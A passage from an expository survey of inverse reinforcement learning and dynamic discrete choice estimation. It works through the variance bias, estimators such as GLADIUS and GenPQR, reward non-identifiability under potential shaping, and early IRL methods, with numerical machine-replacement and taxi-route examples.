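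Later methods therefore replace the list of values with a function that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. Several of them also do without transition probabilities by using the one next state s′ that the records contain, instead of an average over all possible next states. A natural way to fit the function is to make the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation as small as possible. With a single next state, however, the expected squared gap is

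E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s,a))² + γ² Var[V(s′)]

The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which the analyst wants to reduce. The second is the variance of the next state's discounted value.

Suppose an action has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with γ = 0.9. The correct Q is 4.5, which gives a Bellman error of zero. But any single transition gives a target of 0 or 9, so the squared gap between this Q and the target is always 20.25.

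The 20.25 would do no harm if it were constant, but the analyst is also estimating the next states' values, and making them more alike lowers the variance. A fit that gives equal weight to this squared gap and to the squared errors in the two next states' own values will put those values at 1.4 and 8.6 instead of 0 and 10. More data will not correct this. Two independent draws of the next state from the same state and action would correct it, as Kang notes, but records of past behaviour offer only one.

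### Learning from consecutive observations

Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, kept the two-step estimator but changed how it computes R and E. If state s and action a are followed in the data by s′ and a′, then Rₖ(s,a) should on average equal the target fₖ(s,a) + γRₖ(s′,a′). Their first method, the linear semi-gradient, writes R as a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action, and after each observation adjusts the weights to move Rₖ(s,a) towards the target. Their second, approximate value iteration, computes all the targets from the current estimate of R, fits a new R to them by regression, and repeats. Both methods hold the target fixed while adjusting Rₖ(s,a), so they can't reduce the error by flattening future values.

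Neither method needs transition probabilities, but both need functions flexible enough to represent the true totals. Kang also shows that the nudging can diverge when the data over-represent some states. In his example, the first of two states always leads to the second, which leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, γ is 0.99, and the approximation assigns the states values of w and 2w, so the correct w is 0. But 99% of the data come from the first state, where the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Since this target is further from zero than w, each update moves w away from zero. With a step size of 0.1, w grows about a hundredfold in 50 updates.

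How much this matters depends on the recursion. Kang's warning concerns a version that computes the value of a future in which the person always takes the anchor action, while the data come from someone who often does something else. The totals R and E are computed under the person's own choices, so they match the data much better. Kang proves that the linear method converges in this case, provided that states appear in the data with their long-run frequencies.

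### Maximum likelihood with a simulator

An analyst who can simulate the environment can draw as many next states as she likes, so the variance problem does not arise. Zeng and colleagues assume such a simulator, or known transition probabilities, and return to maximum likelihood. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). Adding these terms up over a discounted history cancels every V except the first, so the objective becomes

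average over recorded histories of Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ), minus the average of V(s₀)

V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state under the candidate rewards. Raising the reward of everything the person does would not by itself improve the fit, because V(s₀) would rise too.

Their algorithm, ML-IRL, improves the simulated policy by one step, compares a simulated history with a recorded one, adjusts the rewards by one step, and repeats. It does not solve the person's problem completely for each candidate reward function. If the recorded owner replaces machines more often than the simulated one, the adjustment lowers the estimated cost of replacement.

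Zeng and colleagues prove that, after K rounds, the average squared slope of the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from an error due to approximating Q. The proof assumes that the reward is smooth and bounded and that the environment settles into a long-run pattern under any policy. For a neural-network reward, the result guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes stop improving the fit, which need not be the best fit. For a reward that is linear in features, with a known anchor, the algorithm approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate. When the analyst has records but no simulator, Zeng and colleagues propose fitting a transition model first and penalising the estimate where that model is uncertain.

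### Subtracting the variance

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, work from records alone and remove the variance term directly. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, fits Q together with a second function, ζ(s,a), that learns to predict V(s′). Q minimises the average of

−log π(a|s) + 1[a = a*] × {(r(s,a*) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a*))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a*))²}

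where π and V follow from Q by the softmax and log-sum formulas, and the bracket 1[a = a*] is 1 when the person took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. The first term makes Q fit the choices, which settles the differences between actions. The part in braces settles the level, using the anchor as in Hotz and Miller's inversion, and it contains no unknown reward. In the example with next states worth 0 and 10, the best ζ is 5, so the subtraction removes 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, exactly the unwanted variance. Once the fitting is done, the rewards are Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

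The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. Kang and colleagues prove that it reaches the global optimum even though the objective is not convex. They assume that an anchor reward is known in every state, that the family of functions contains the true Q, and that no change in the parameters leaves Q almost unaffected. They argue that sufficiently deep and wide neural networks satisfy the last condition with high probability.

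They tested GLADIUS on simulated buses with 20 mileage levels. Maintenance costs 1 per level, a replacement costs 5, γ is 0.95, and each month of running adds one to four levels with equal probability. Each bus supplies 100 months of data. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, weighted by how often each state and action occurs.

| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's algorithm | ML-IRL | Fitting choices only |
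|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 80.55 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 72.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 46.45 |

The last column shows results for a network that fits the choice probabilities without using the Bellman equation. It can reproduce the manager's choices, but the rewards it implies are very inaccurate.

It is odd that the neural network did better than Rust's algorithm and ML-IRL, which had the true transition probabilities and the correct straight-line cost function. Up to 1,000 buses, the differences are small relative to their standard errors. At 5,000, the difference is larger, at least between GLADIUS and Rust's algorithm (0.12 against 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.06). Kang and colleagues attribute the result to the concentration of the data at mileages 1 to 5, where the network is very accurate. GLADIUS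 may also benefit from taking the anchor's reward as given, whereas Rust's method normally estimates both costs. Outside the data, Rust's algorithm is more accurate. At mileage 10, which does not occur in the sample they examine, the true reward for maintenance is −10, GLADIUS estimates −9.36, and Rust's algorithm estimates −10.12.

In a second test, they added variables that affect neither costs nor mileage, without telling the algorithm that these were irrelevant. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24% with two extra variables to 6.07% with 20 and 11.35% with 100. With 100 extra variables, there would be too many states to list. But the test measures how well the network ignores irrelevant variables, which is easier than learning a reward that depends on a hundred relevant ones.

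### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) goes back to two separate steps, each of which standard software can carry out. The method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict the person's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π(a|s). It then fits a function H by repeated regression so that

H(s,a) = log π(a|s) − r(s,a*) + γE[H(s′,a*)]

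and computes the rewards as r(s,a) = H(s,a) − H(s,a*) + r(s,a*). For the two-state machine, H(s,replace) comes out at 4.055 and 4.755, which are the values from the inversion with their signs reversed. The method is thus Hotz and Miller's calculation in a form that can handle many states. Each regression keeps the previous H fixed in its target, as in approximate value iteration, and so avoids the variance bias.

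The error bounds assume that the person takes every action with a probability safely above zero, that the data cover the states the anchor action would lead to, and that the regression functions can closely approximate each new target. The first condition matters a lot in practice because, when someone almost never takes an action, a small error in its estimated probability becomes a large error in its logarithm.

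The simulations compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that learns the level of Q only from observations of the anchor action. With 200 histories in which the anchor made up 16% of actions, the mean squared error of the rewards, averaged over 100 runs, was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 histories and an anchor share of 25%, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, anchor observations became scarce again, and DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Transitions in this environment are deterministic, so the next state's value has no variance, and the comparison does not test how such variance would affect the two methods.

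GenPQR also works without a known anchor reward if the analyst knows the average reward in each state over a specified mix of actions. One simulation with 20 actions estimated that average from a second dataset, which recorded states and outcomes but not actions. With 100 histories in the second dataset, this was about as accurate as assuming the correct anchor reward. With 5,000, it cut the mean squared error from 0.443 to 0.210.

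## From 1994: what choices leave undetermined about rewards

Hotz and Miller's inversion works only if the analyst knows the reward of an anchor action in every state. Rust's bus model has no anchor, but it assumes that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage. More data would not have made these assumptions unnecessary, because Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that many different reward functions lead to exactly the same choices. Economists say that the reward is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data on behaviour would not determine it. In machine learning, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) reached the same family of rewards by asking what an engineer can add to a machine's reward without changing its best behaviour.

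### Potential shaping

Suppose the analyst knows γ, the transition probabilities and the person's whole policy, and measures rewards in units of σ. She picks any number c(s) for each state and changes the true reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) c(s′)

Potential shaping gives the person a bonus of c(s) for being in state s and subtracts the discounted bonus she can expect in the next state. By the shaping theorem, a change to the rewards leaves the softmax policy intact if and only if it has this form.

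For the first part, suppose that each state's value rises from V(s) to V(s) + c(s). The new Q is then

r(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + c(s′)] = Q(s,a) + c(s)

The value of every action in state s rises by the same amount, c(s), so the choice probabilities don't change. The log-sum also rises by c(s), which means the guessed values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Since that equation has only one solution, the guessed values are correct.

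For the second part, the softmax rule implies that log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Any other reward with the same policy satisfies this equation with its own values Ṽ. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels log π, so the two rewards differ by potential shaping with c = Ṽ − V.

The last equation also shows that behaviour reveals log π but nothing about V. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that whatever values an analyst assigns to the states, exactly one reward function yields those values together with the observed policy. (Their decision maker earns a bonus for randomising instead of receiving shocks, but Kang proves that the two models have the same equations.) Counting the rewards in Zurcher's problem leads to the same conclusion. There are 90 mileage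 steps and two actions, so there are 180 rewards. His policy supplies only 90 numbers, because the two probabilities at each mileage add up to one. That leaves 90 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Less random behaviour would leave the reward even less determined. A perfect maximiser's choices show which action is best in each state but not by how much. As Cao and colleagues point out, a reward that is the same for every state and action would then fit any behaviour, because every action would be equally good.

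### A reward that always fits

Setting V to zero everywhere leaves r(s,a) = log π(a|s), a reward function that reproduces the policy exactly. For the two-state machine, the rewards are −0.23 for keeping a good machine and −1.60 for replacing it, and −0.53 and −0.89 for the same actions when the machine is worn. In each state, the log-sum of these rewards is the logarithm of the total probability, which is log 1 = 0. The future is therefore worth zero whatever the owner does, so it does not affect her choice.

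This holds for every γ, because zero discounted at any rate is still zero. An analyst who puts no restrictions on rewards therefore can't learn from choices whether someone looks ahead. This is why Rust's myopic and forward-looking models fitted Zurcher's decisions identically once he let running costs follow any curve.

### A wrong anchor

The undetermined numbers can be recovered by assuming that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong reward for the anchor fits the data as well as the right one.

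In the machine example, suppose that the analyst wrongly assumes that keeping always pays 0, although keeping a worn machine really pays −1. Then c must satisfy two equations:

Good: 0 + c(good) − 0.9 c(worn) = 0

Worn: −1 + c(worn) − 0.9 c(worn) = 0

The second equation gives c(worn) = 10, and the first then gives c(good) = 9. The reward for replacing a good machine becomes −2 + 9 − 0.9 × 9 = −1.1, and the reward for replacing a worn one becomes −2 + 10 − 0.9 × 9 = −0.1. These rewards lead to the same choices as the true ones.

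Now suppose a new kind of upkeep stops good machines from wearing out. A worn machine stays worn until the owner replaces it.

| | True rewards | Wrong anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a worn machine | −1 | 0 |
| Replace a good machine | −2 | −1.1 |
| Replace a worn machine | −2 | −0.1 |
| Chance of replacing a good machine now | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Chance of replacing a worn machine now | 40.9% | 40.9% |
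| Chance of replacing a good machine with upkeep | 11.9% | 25.0% |
| Chance of replacing a worn machine with upkeep | 61.8% | 30.7% |

With upkeep, keeping and replacing a good machine both lead to a good machine next month, so the choice depends only on the immediate rewards, which differ by 2 under the true rewards and by 1.1 under the wrong ones.

The wrong rewards predict the wrong direction for both changes. The owner actually replaces worn machines more often, since a good machine now lasts. The analyst expects her to replace them less often, because the analyst believes that a worn machine costs nothing to run and is cheaper to replace than a good one.

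The theorem fails here because the shaping term contains the old transition probabilities. Ng, Harada and Russell's term depends on the state that actually follows, so it adjusts to new transitions and leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. For the same adjustment here, the wrong reward for keeping a good machine would have to rise from 0 to 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 when upkeep arrives. The analyst can't make that correction without knowing c, which would already give her the true rewards.

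Economists also face this problem. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) considers firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. A firm's choices can't separately determine its entry cost, its fixed cost of operating and the scrap value it recovers when it leaves, so researchers usually set one of these to zero. If they set the fixed cost to zero, operating looks too profitable, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values come out too high to compensate. The model then exaggerates how much a percentage subsidy to entry would increase turnover. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry costs come out too low, or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

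### Predictions that need no anchor

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. Economists call a prediction for changed conditions a counterfactual, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive a test that covers almost any change an analyst might consider. The test uses only the transition probabilities and the proposed change. If γ and the transitions stay the same, the shaping theorem shows directly that an analyst with a wrong anchor can still predict behaviour correctly after any of these changes:

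- Adding a fixed amount to some rewards, such as a tuition subsidy or a bonus for teachers who turn up to class. The true and the wrong rewards still differ by the same shaping term after the addition.
- Removing an action, as long as the states stay the same. The shaping term still shifts all the remaining actions in a state equally.
- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which merely multiplies c by that number.

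Percentage changes to some of the rewards generally fail the test. Suppose the government pays 1 towards each replacement of a machine. With either set of rewards in the table, the analyst correctly predicts that the owner will replace a worn machine 61% of the time. If the government instead pays half the true cost of 2, the subsidy is the same, and the owner behaves the same way. But the analyst with the wrong anchor takes half of 1.1 and half of 0.1, and predicts 44%.

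Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Rust's demand curve for engines. If the cost of a replacement may vary with mileage in an unknown way, Zurcher's choices don't determine how he would respond to a 10% rise in that cost. Rust could predict Zurcher's response because he assumed the cost was the same at every mileage.

When a new action is added, the analyst can predict how often people will choose it only if its reward and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing actions. She can predict how one group would choose with another group's rewards if she transfers the rewards for all actions and both groups face the same transitions, but not if she transfers the rewards for only some actions.

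Predictions about changes in the transitions themselves, such as the new upkeep, usually fail too, but many published studies make some of them possible by adding assumptions. They divide the state into things people influence, such as whether a firm is already in the market, and things they don't, such as demand. They then assume that demand affects profits through a known formula with a few unknown coefficients. If demand varies enough, the firm's choices determine those coefficients and leave only its fixed costs undetermined. The analyst can then predict the effect of more volatile demand, if the formula is right.

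Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. With a fixed subsidy, the wrong rewards misstate a person's value by c(s) both before and after the subsidy, so the predicted gain is still correct. If all rewards double, the error grows from c(s) to 2c(s), so the predicted change in welfare is wrong even though the predicted behaviour is right.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested how much this matters with data on American farmland. An earlier study by Scott (2013) had assumed that some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a measure of V, the quantity that choices leave open. This let them test Scott's assumption, and they rejected it. The models with and without the assumption predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns. But they predicted different effects,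 even in direction, for an increase in replanting costs, such as a fertiliser tax would cause. The test itself relies on land markets pricing fields at what they are worth to their owners.

### Comparing policies

An analyst may also want to know how well one policy would serve the person compared with another. Under a shaped reward, the discounted total along any history changes by

[c(s₀) − γc(s₁)] + γ[c(s₁) − γc(s₂)] + … = c(s₀)

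All the later terms cancel. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state. So the difference in value between two policies is the same for every reward that fits the choices.

Suppose the owner starts with a good machine and compares two rules, never replacing it or replacing it whenever it is worn. Leaving the shocks aside, the true rewards give totals of −9.00 and −9.47. With log π as the reward, the totals are −4.96 and −5.43, and with the wrong anchor they are 0 and −0.47. Never replacing is better by 0.47 under all three rewards.

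Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this result to avoid inferring the true reward. They estimate log π with any flexible classifier, such as a neural network, and treat it as the reward. The same approach also gives what the person would gain or lose if some actions were removed and she adapted. The comparison must use the same transitions and the same γ that governed the observed choices, since the cancellation depends on both.

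Van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, which flexible methods generally lack. A neural network's errors in estimating log π would normally bias the comparison. To correct for this, they add a weighted average of the gaps between what people did and what the network predicted, and a similar term for the states that followed. Each remaining error is a product of two estimation errors, so it becomes negligible in large samples even if the network's estimates improve fairly slowly with more data. The intervals require every action to have a probability safely above zero in every state.

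### Ranges instead of single answers

When several reward functions fit the observed choices but give different predictions, the analyst can report the whole range of predictions. Without further assumptions, that range may be too wide to be useful. For a good machine with upkeep, the difference in reward between keeping and replacing is 2 − 0.9 × [c(worn) − c(good)]. Since c can take any values, the predicted probability of replacement can be anything between 0 and 1.

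A little outside knowledge can narrow the prediction considerably. If the analyst knows that replacing a machine costs the same whether it is good or worn, then c(worn) must equal c(good), and the prediction is 11.9% again, even if she doesn't know the cost itself. If she knows only that the two costs differ by at most 0.5, the probability lies between 7.9% and 17.5%.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and then treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option that does best in the worst case across all the rewards that fit. In this example, that option is the midpoint forecast, 12.7%, which is wrong by at most 4.8 percentage points. This maximum error measures how uninformative the data are for the analyst's purpose, so she can use it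 to decide whether she needs more. A worst-case rule can be too cautious if some of the rewards are far-fetched, but any other rule requires judging which rewards are more likely.

### Observing people in several environments

Observing the same person under different transitions is the most direct way to learn more about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments usually determine the reward up to a constant. In each environment, log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). The reward is the same in both, so subtracting one environment's equations from the other's removes it and leaves one linear equation for each state and action. Each state has two unknown values, one per environment.

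Suppose the analyst sees the machine's owner both before and after the new upkeep arrives:

1. With upkeep, the owner replaces a good machine 11.9% of the time. Both actions lead to the same future, so the log odds of 2 are the difference in reward between keeping and replacing it.
2. Before upkeep, the log odds for a good machine were 1.37. The missing 0.63 was the discounted advantage of having a good machine next month, so V(good) − V(worn) = 0.63/0.9 = 0.70.
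3. Before upkeep, the log odds for a worn machine were 0.37. Adding the same 0.63 gives a difference in reward of 1.
4. Putting the difference in values into the equation for each action shows that replacing a good machine and replacing a worn one have the same reward.

The rewards are therefore 0, −1, −2 and −2, plus an unknown constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The analyst has now inferred that replacement has the same reward in both states, which she previously had to assume.

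An analyst can also narrow down the rewards by observing two people who have the same rewards but different discount factors, or one person who faces a deadline. In the last month before a factory closes, for example, the owner's choices reveal differences in immediate rewards because the future no longer matters. Her choices in earlier months then reveal how much she values each state. Cao and colleagues prove that using a deadline works when rewards do not change over time, the analyst knows what each state is worth at the end, and the person's actions lead through a sufficiently varied mix of states.

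If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities turn into large errors in the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that identification can fail when some state variables are outside people's control. A person may enjoy sunny days, for example, but if nothing she does affects the weather, her choices won't reveal this in any environment. An analyst doesn't need to know it to predict what she will do, and the paper gives a weaker condition under which behaviour in new environments can be predicted without recovering the full reward.

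### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often expensive, so it helps to know which environments would be most informative. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose environments from a fixed list. It first tries the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one where behaviour is most sensitive to the aspects of the reward that are still most uncertain.

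After the first phase, the largest loss from acting on the inferred reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of listed environments. In environments outside the list, some loss can remain however many demonstrations there are, because those environments may depend on aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

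Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts in 100 random mazes, each with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. When such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no square within reach is better than another.

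In a second test, the algorithm had ten environments that differed to varying degrees. The researchers measured the largest loss in 1,000 new environments. After 100 demonstrations, this loss was 0.14 for the full method, 0.20 for cycling through the ten environments and 0.24 for observing a single environment. Choosing between the environments brought no benefit when all ten revealed the same information.

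The experts in these tests followed the softmax rule exactly, with a noise scale that the algorithm knew, and had the same reward in every environment. For people, the second assumption may be harder to defend. Someone who drives differently in a simulator may be responding to different road conditions, but she may also care less about a simulated crash.

### Identifying the discount factor

So far, the analyst has known γ. To infer it, she needs a variable that affects the future but not current rewards. Economists call the assumption that a variable doesn't affect current rewards an exclusion restriction. The study of textbook buyers used the chance that a new edition will appear soon, which affects a book's resale value but not how useful it is this term.

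In the machine example, news that the factory will close at the end of the month lowers the owner's probability of replacing a worn machine from 41% to 27%. This month's rewards stay the same, but the log odds of keeping the machine rise from 0.37 to 1. This increase of 0.63 equals γ × [V(good) − V(worn)]. If replacing a machine costs the same in both states, applying Hotz and Miller's inversion to her usual choice probabilities gives V(good) − V(worn) = 0.70, whatever γ is. Dividing 0.63 by 0.70 gives γ = 0.9.

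Rawat and Rust credit Abbring and Daljord (2020) with showing that suitable restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor γ when people's beliefs about transitions are correct. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. These results concern people who discount every period by the same factor, not people with present bias, who give extra weight to the present.

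### Assuming correct beliefs

The transition probabilities in all these calculations should be the ones the person believes in, because her beliefs guide her choices. Analysts rarely observe beliefs, so they usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which the analyst can estimate by counting observed transitions. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. Without it, the analyst would have to infer a probability for every combination of state, action and next state from the same choices, which already leave the rewards undetermined.

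Suppose the owner of the machine distrusts her supplier and believes that a replacement has only a 50% chance of being good, when in fact replacements are always good. With her true rewards, she now replaces a good machine 16% of the time and a worn one 34% of the time. An analyst who assumes that her beliefs are correct can fit these choices perfectly, even with the right restrictions on rewards, but will misinterpret her distrust as a higher replacement cost, 2.34 instead of 2. If the supplier then convinces the owner that its machines are reliable, she will replace a worn machine 41% of the time, while the analyst predicts no change.

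Choices alone can't distinguish these two explanations, and more explanations are possible if the analyst doesn't know how the owner turns beliefs and rewards into decisions. Asking people what they expect would help, as would an experiment that tells them the true probabilities.

When the rewards are known, an analyst can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers used the directions in which players served at each score to infer how the players believed each direction affected their chances. The researchers still had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

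## From 2000: inverse reinforcement learning arrives at the same model

Economists had been inferring rewards from choices over time for more than a decade when computer scientists took up the problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell wanted to help explain how people and animals learn, and to let a machine with the right reward teach itself a task that is hard to specify by hand. Within ten years this work had led to the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation without using shocks.

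### Rewards that make behaviour optimal

The person in Ng and Russell's model always takes the best action. In the simplest version, her reward depends only on her state, so actions matter only for where they lead. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a reward function then fits her behaviour if, in every state, no other action would give the next state a higher expected value than the action she takes.

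Suppose the owner of the two-state machine can replace it for free and does so every month. Replacing it leads to a good machine and keeping it leads to a worn one, so a reward function passes the test if its reward for a good machine is at least as high as for a worn one. Rewards of 1 for good and 0 for worn pass, and so do 1,000 and −1,000. Rewards of 0 and 0 also pass, because every choice is optimal when all rewards are zero.

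To exclude it, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the person's action beats the second-best one by the largest margin. Martin describes this as a heuristic in a university lecture. With γ = 0.9, the owner's margin is 0.9 times the difference in reward between a good machine and a worn one. This margin grows without limit as the rewards are scaled up, so the analyst has to cap them. The inferred rewards are then the cap for a good machine and minus the cap for a worn one, so the analyst's choice of cap determines how much the owner seems to care.

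The method works poorly for people who act inconsistently. If the owner replaces some worn machines and keeps others, both actions must be optimal under the inferred reward. This is possible only if good and worn machines have the same reward, which would fit any owner's behavior.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), pursued the easier goal of performing as well as the expert without necessarily finding her reward. Like many economists, they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. If a learner's totals match the expert's, the two policies are equally good for any weights θ. For example, if a learner matches the expert's motorway miles and left turns, it does equally well by her standards, even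 if nobody knows how much she dislikes left turns.

Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It searches for reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the first step to training a classifier that distinguishes the expert from her imitators. The weights only have to separate the expert from the other policies, so they may not reflect what she wants.

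Different behaviours can also match the same totals. Suppose a driver can take three routes that differ only in their number of left turns, which are 0, 1 and 2, and she averages half a left turn per trip. A learner could match this average by splitting trips equally between the first two routes, or by taking the first route 75% of the time and the third 25%.

### Errors around noise-free values

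Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), allow for inconsistent choices and uncertainty about the reward. They start with a probability distribution over reward functions and use Bayes' rule to update it after each observed choice, which gives a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. The probability of a choice follows the softmax rule, but Q comes from the ordinary Bellman equation, with a maximum where Rust's model has a log-sum. Rawat and Rust report that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward under a Laplace starting distribution, which favours rewards near zero.

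The person in this model makes errors but plans as though she will never make another. For example, suppose the machine's owner has her usual rewards of 0 for keeping a good machine, −1 for keeping a worn one and −2 for replacing either, with σ = 1. Her best plan is never to replace the machine. If she followed that plan from then on, keeping would be better than replacing by 1.1 for a good machine and by 0.1 for a worn one, so she replaces a good machine 25% of the time and a worn one 48% of the time. In Rust's model, the same rewards give 20% and 41%.

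An analyst who applied Ramachandran and Amir's rule to Rust's owner could still fit her choices perfectly. But the analyst would have to use a replacement cost of 2.27 instead of 2, because they would overestimate how much a good machine is worth to her next month.

### The least committed distribution

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching and used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the behaviours that match. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and log 2, or 0.69, for an even split between two outcomes. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 that one should pick the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what one knows, because any other assumes something extra.

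When each action has a certain outcome, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(Σₖ θₖ × total of feature k along the path)

Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally likely. For the driver who averages half a left turn, the three routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Each extra left turn multiplies the probability by 0.43, so each turn has a reward of log 0.43, or about −0.83. The method finds this reward weight by matching the driver's average, rather than assuming it.

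### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that all drivers gave these features the same weights whatever their destination.

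The other 7,403 trips served as the test. Given the start and end of each trip, each model predicted the route.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax around noise-free values | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

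Maximum entropy did best on every measure. The differences were statistically significant at the 1% level but not large, since predicting the fastest route already matched 72% of the distance. The clearest gain is in the last column, where a difference of 1.06 means the model gave the routes drivers took about 2.9 times the probability, on a geometric average. The model matched nearly 80% of the distance, which Rawat and Rust misreport as the share of paths it predicted correctly. It matched 90% or more of the route on only 53% of trips.

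The third model in the table uses Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a driver who has three equally good routes. One route leaves the starting point on its own road, and the other two share a road before they split. The two roads are equally good, so the model gives each a 50% chance, and the two routes that share a road get 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a one-third chance. Machine-learning researchers call the 50–25–25 pattern label bias, and Ziebart and colleagues consider it a fault because equally good routes should be equally likely.

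The example of the red and blue buses suggests that this depends on the routes. If the two routes that share a road differ only by one street near the end, a real driver may well treat them as one option, choosing each of them 25% of the time and the third route 50%. Giving each route a third makes sense if all three are distinct alternatives, each with its own chance of being the right choice on the day. Rust's model also gives each route a third, because his driver expects new shocks at the second junction and values having a choice there.

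### When outcomes are uncertain

Unlike taking a road, many actions have uncertain outcomes. For these, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, assuming that this randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation models people as risk-seeking because it uses the logarithm of the average of exp(V(s′)) to value an action, whereas the soft Bellman equation uses the average of V(s′).

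Suppose one action leads to a state worth 5 and another, the gamble, leads to a state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, with γ = 1 and no immediate rewards. Under the soft Bellman equation, both actions are worth 5, so a person takes each half the time. Under the path formula, the gamble is worth log((e⁰ + e¹⁰)/2) = 9.3, so she takes it 99% of the time. If she in fact takes it half the time, an analyst using the path formula would infer that she strongly dislikes something about the gamble.

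The entropy of a path includes luck as well as choice, so in 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced it with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the person's actions at the time she takes them. For taxi routes, the two entropies are the same.

### From causal entropy to softmax

Let μₖ be the expert's average discounted total of feature k. Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy that maximises

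E[Σₜ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ fₖ(sₜ,aₜ)] = μₖ for every k

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier, θₖ, and add it to the objective:

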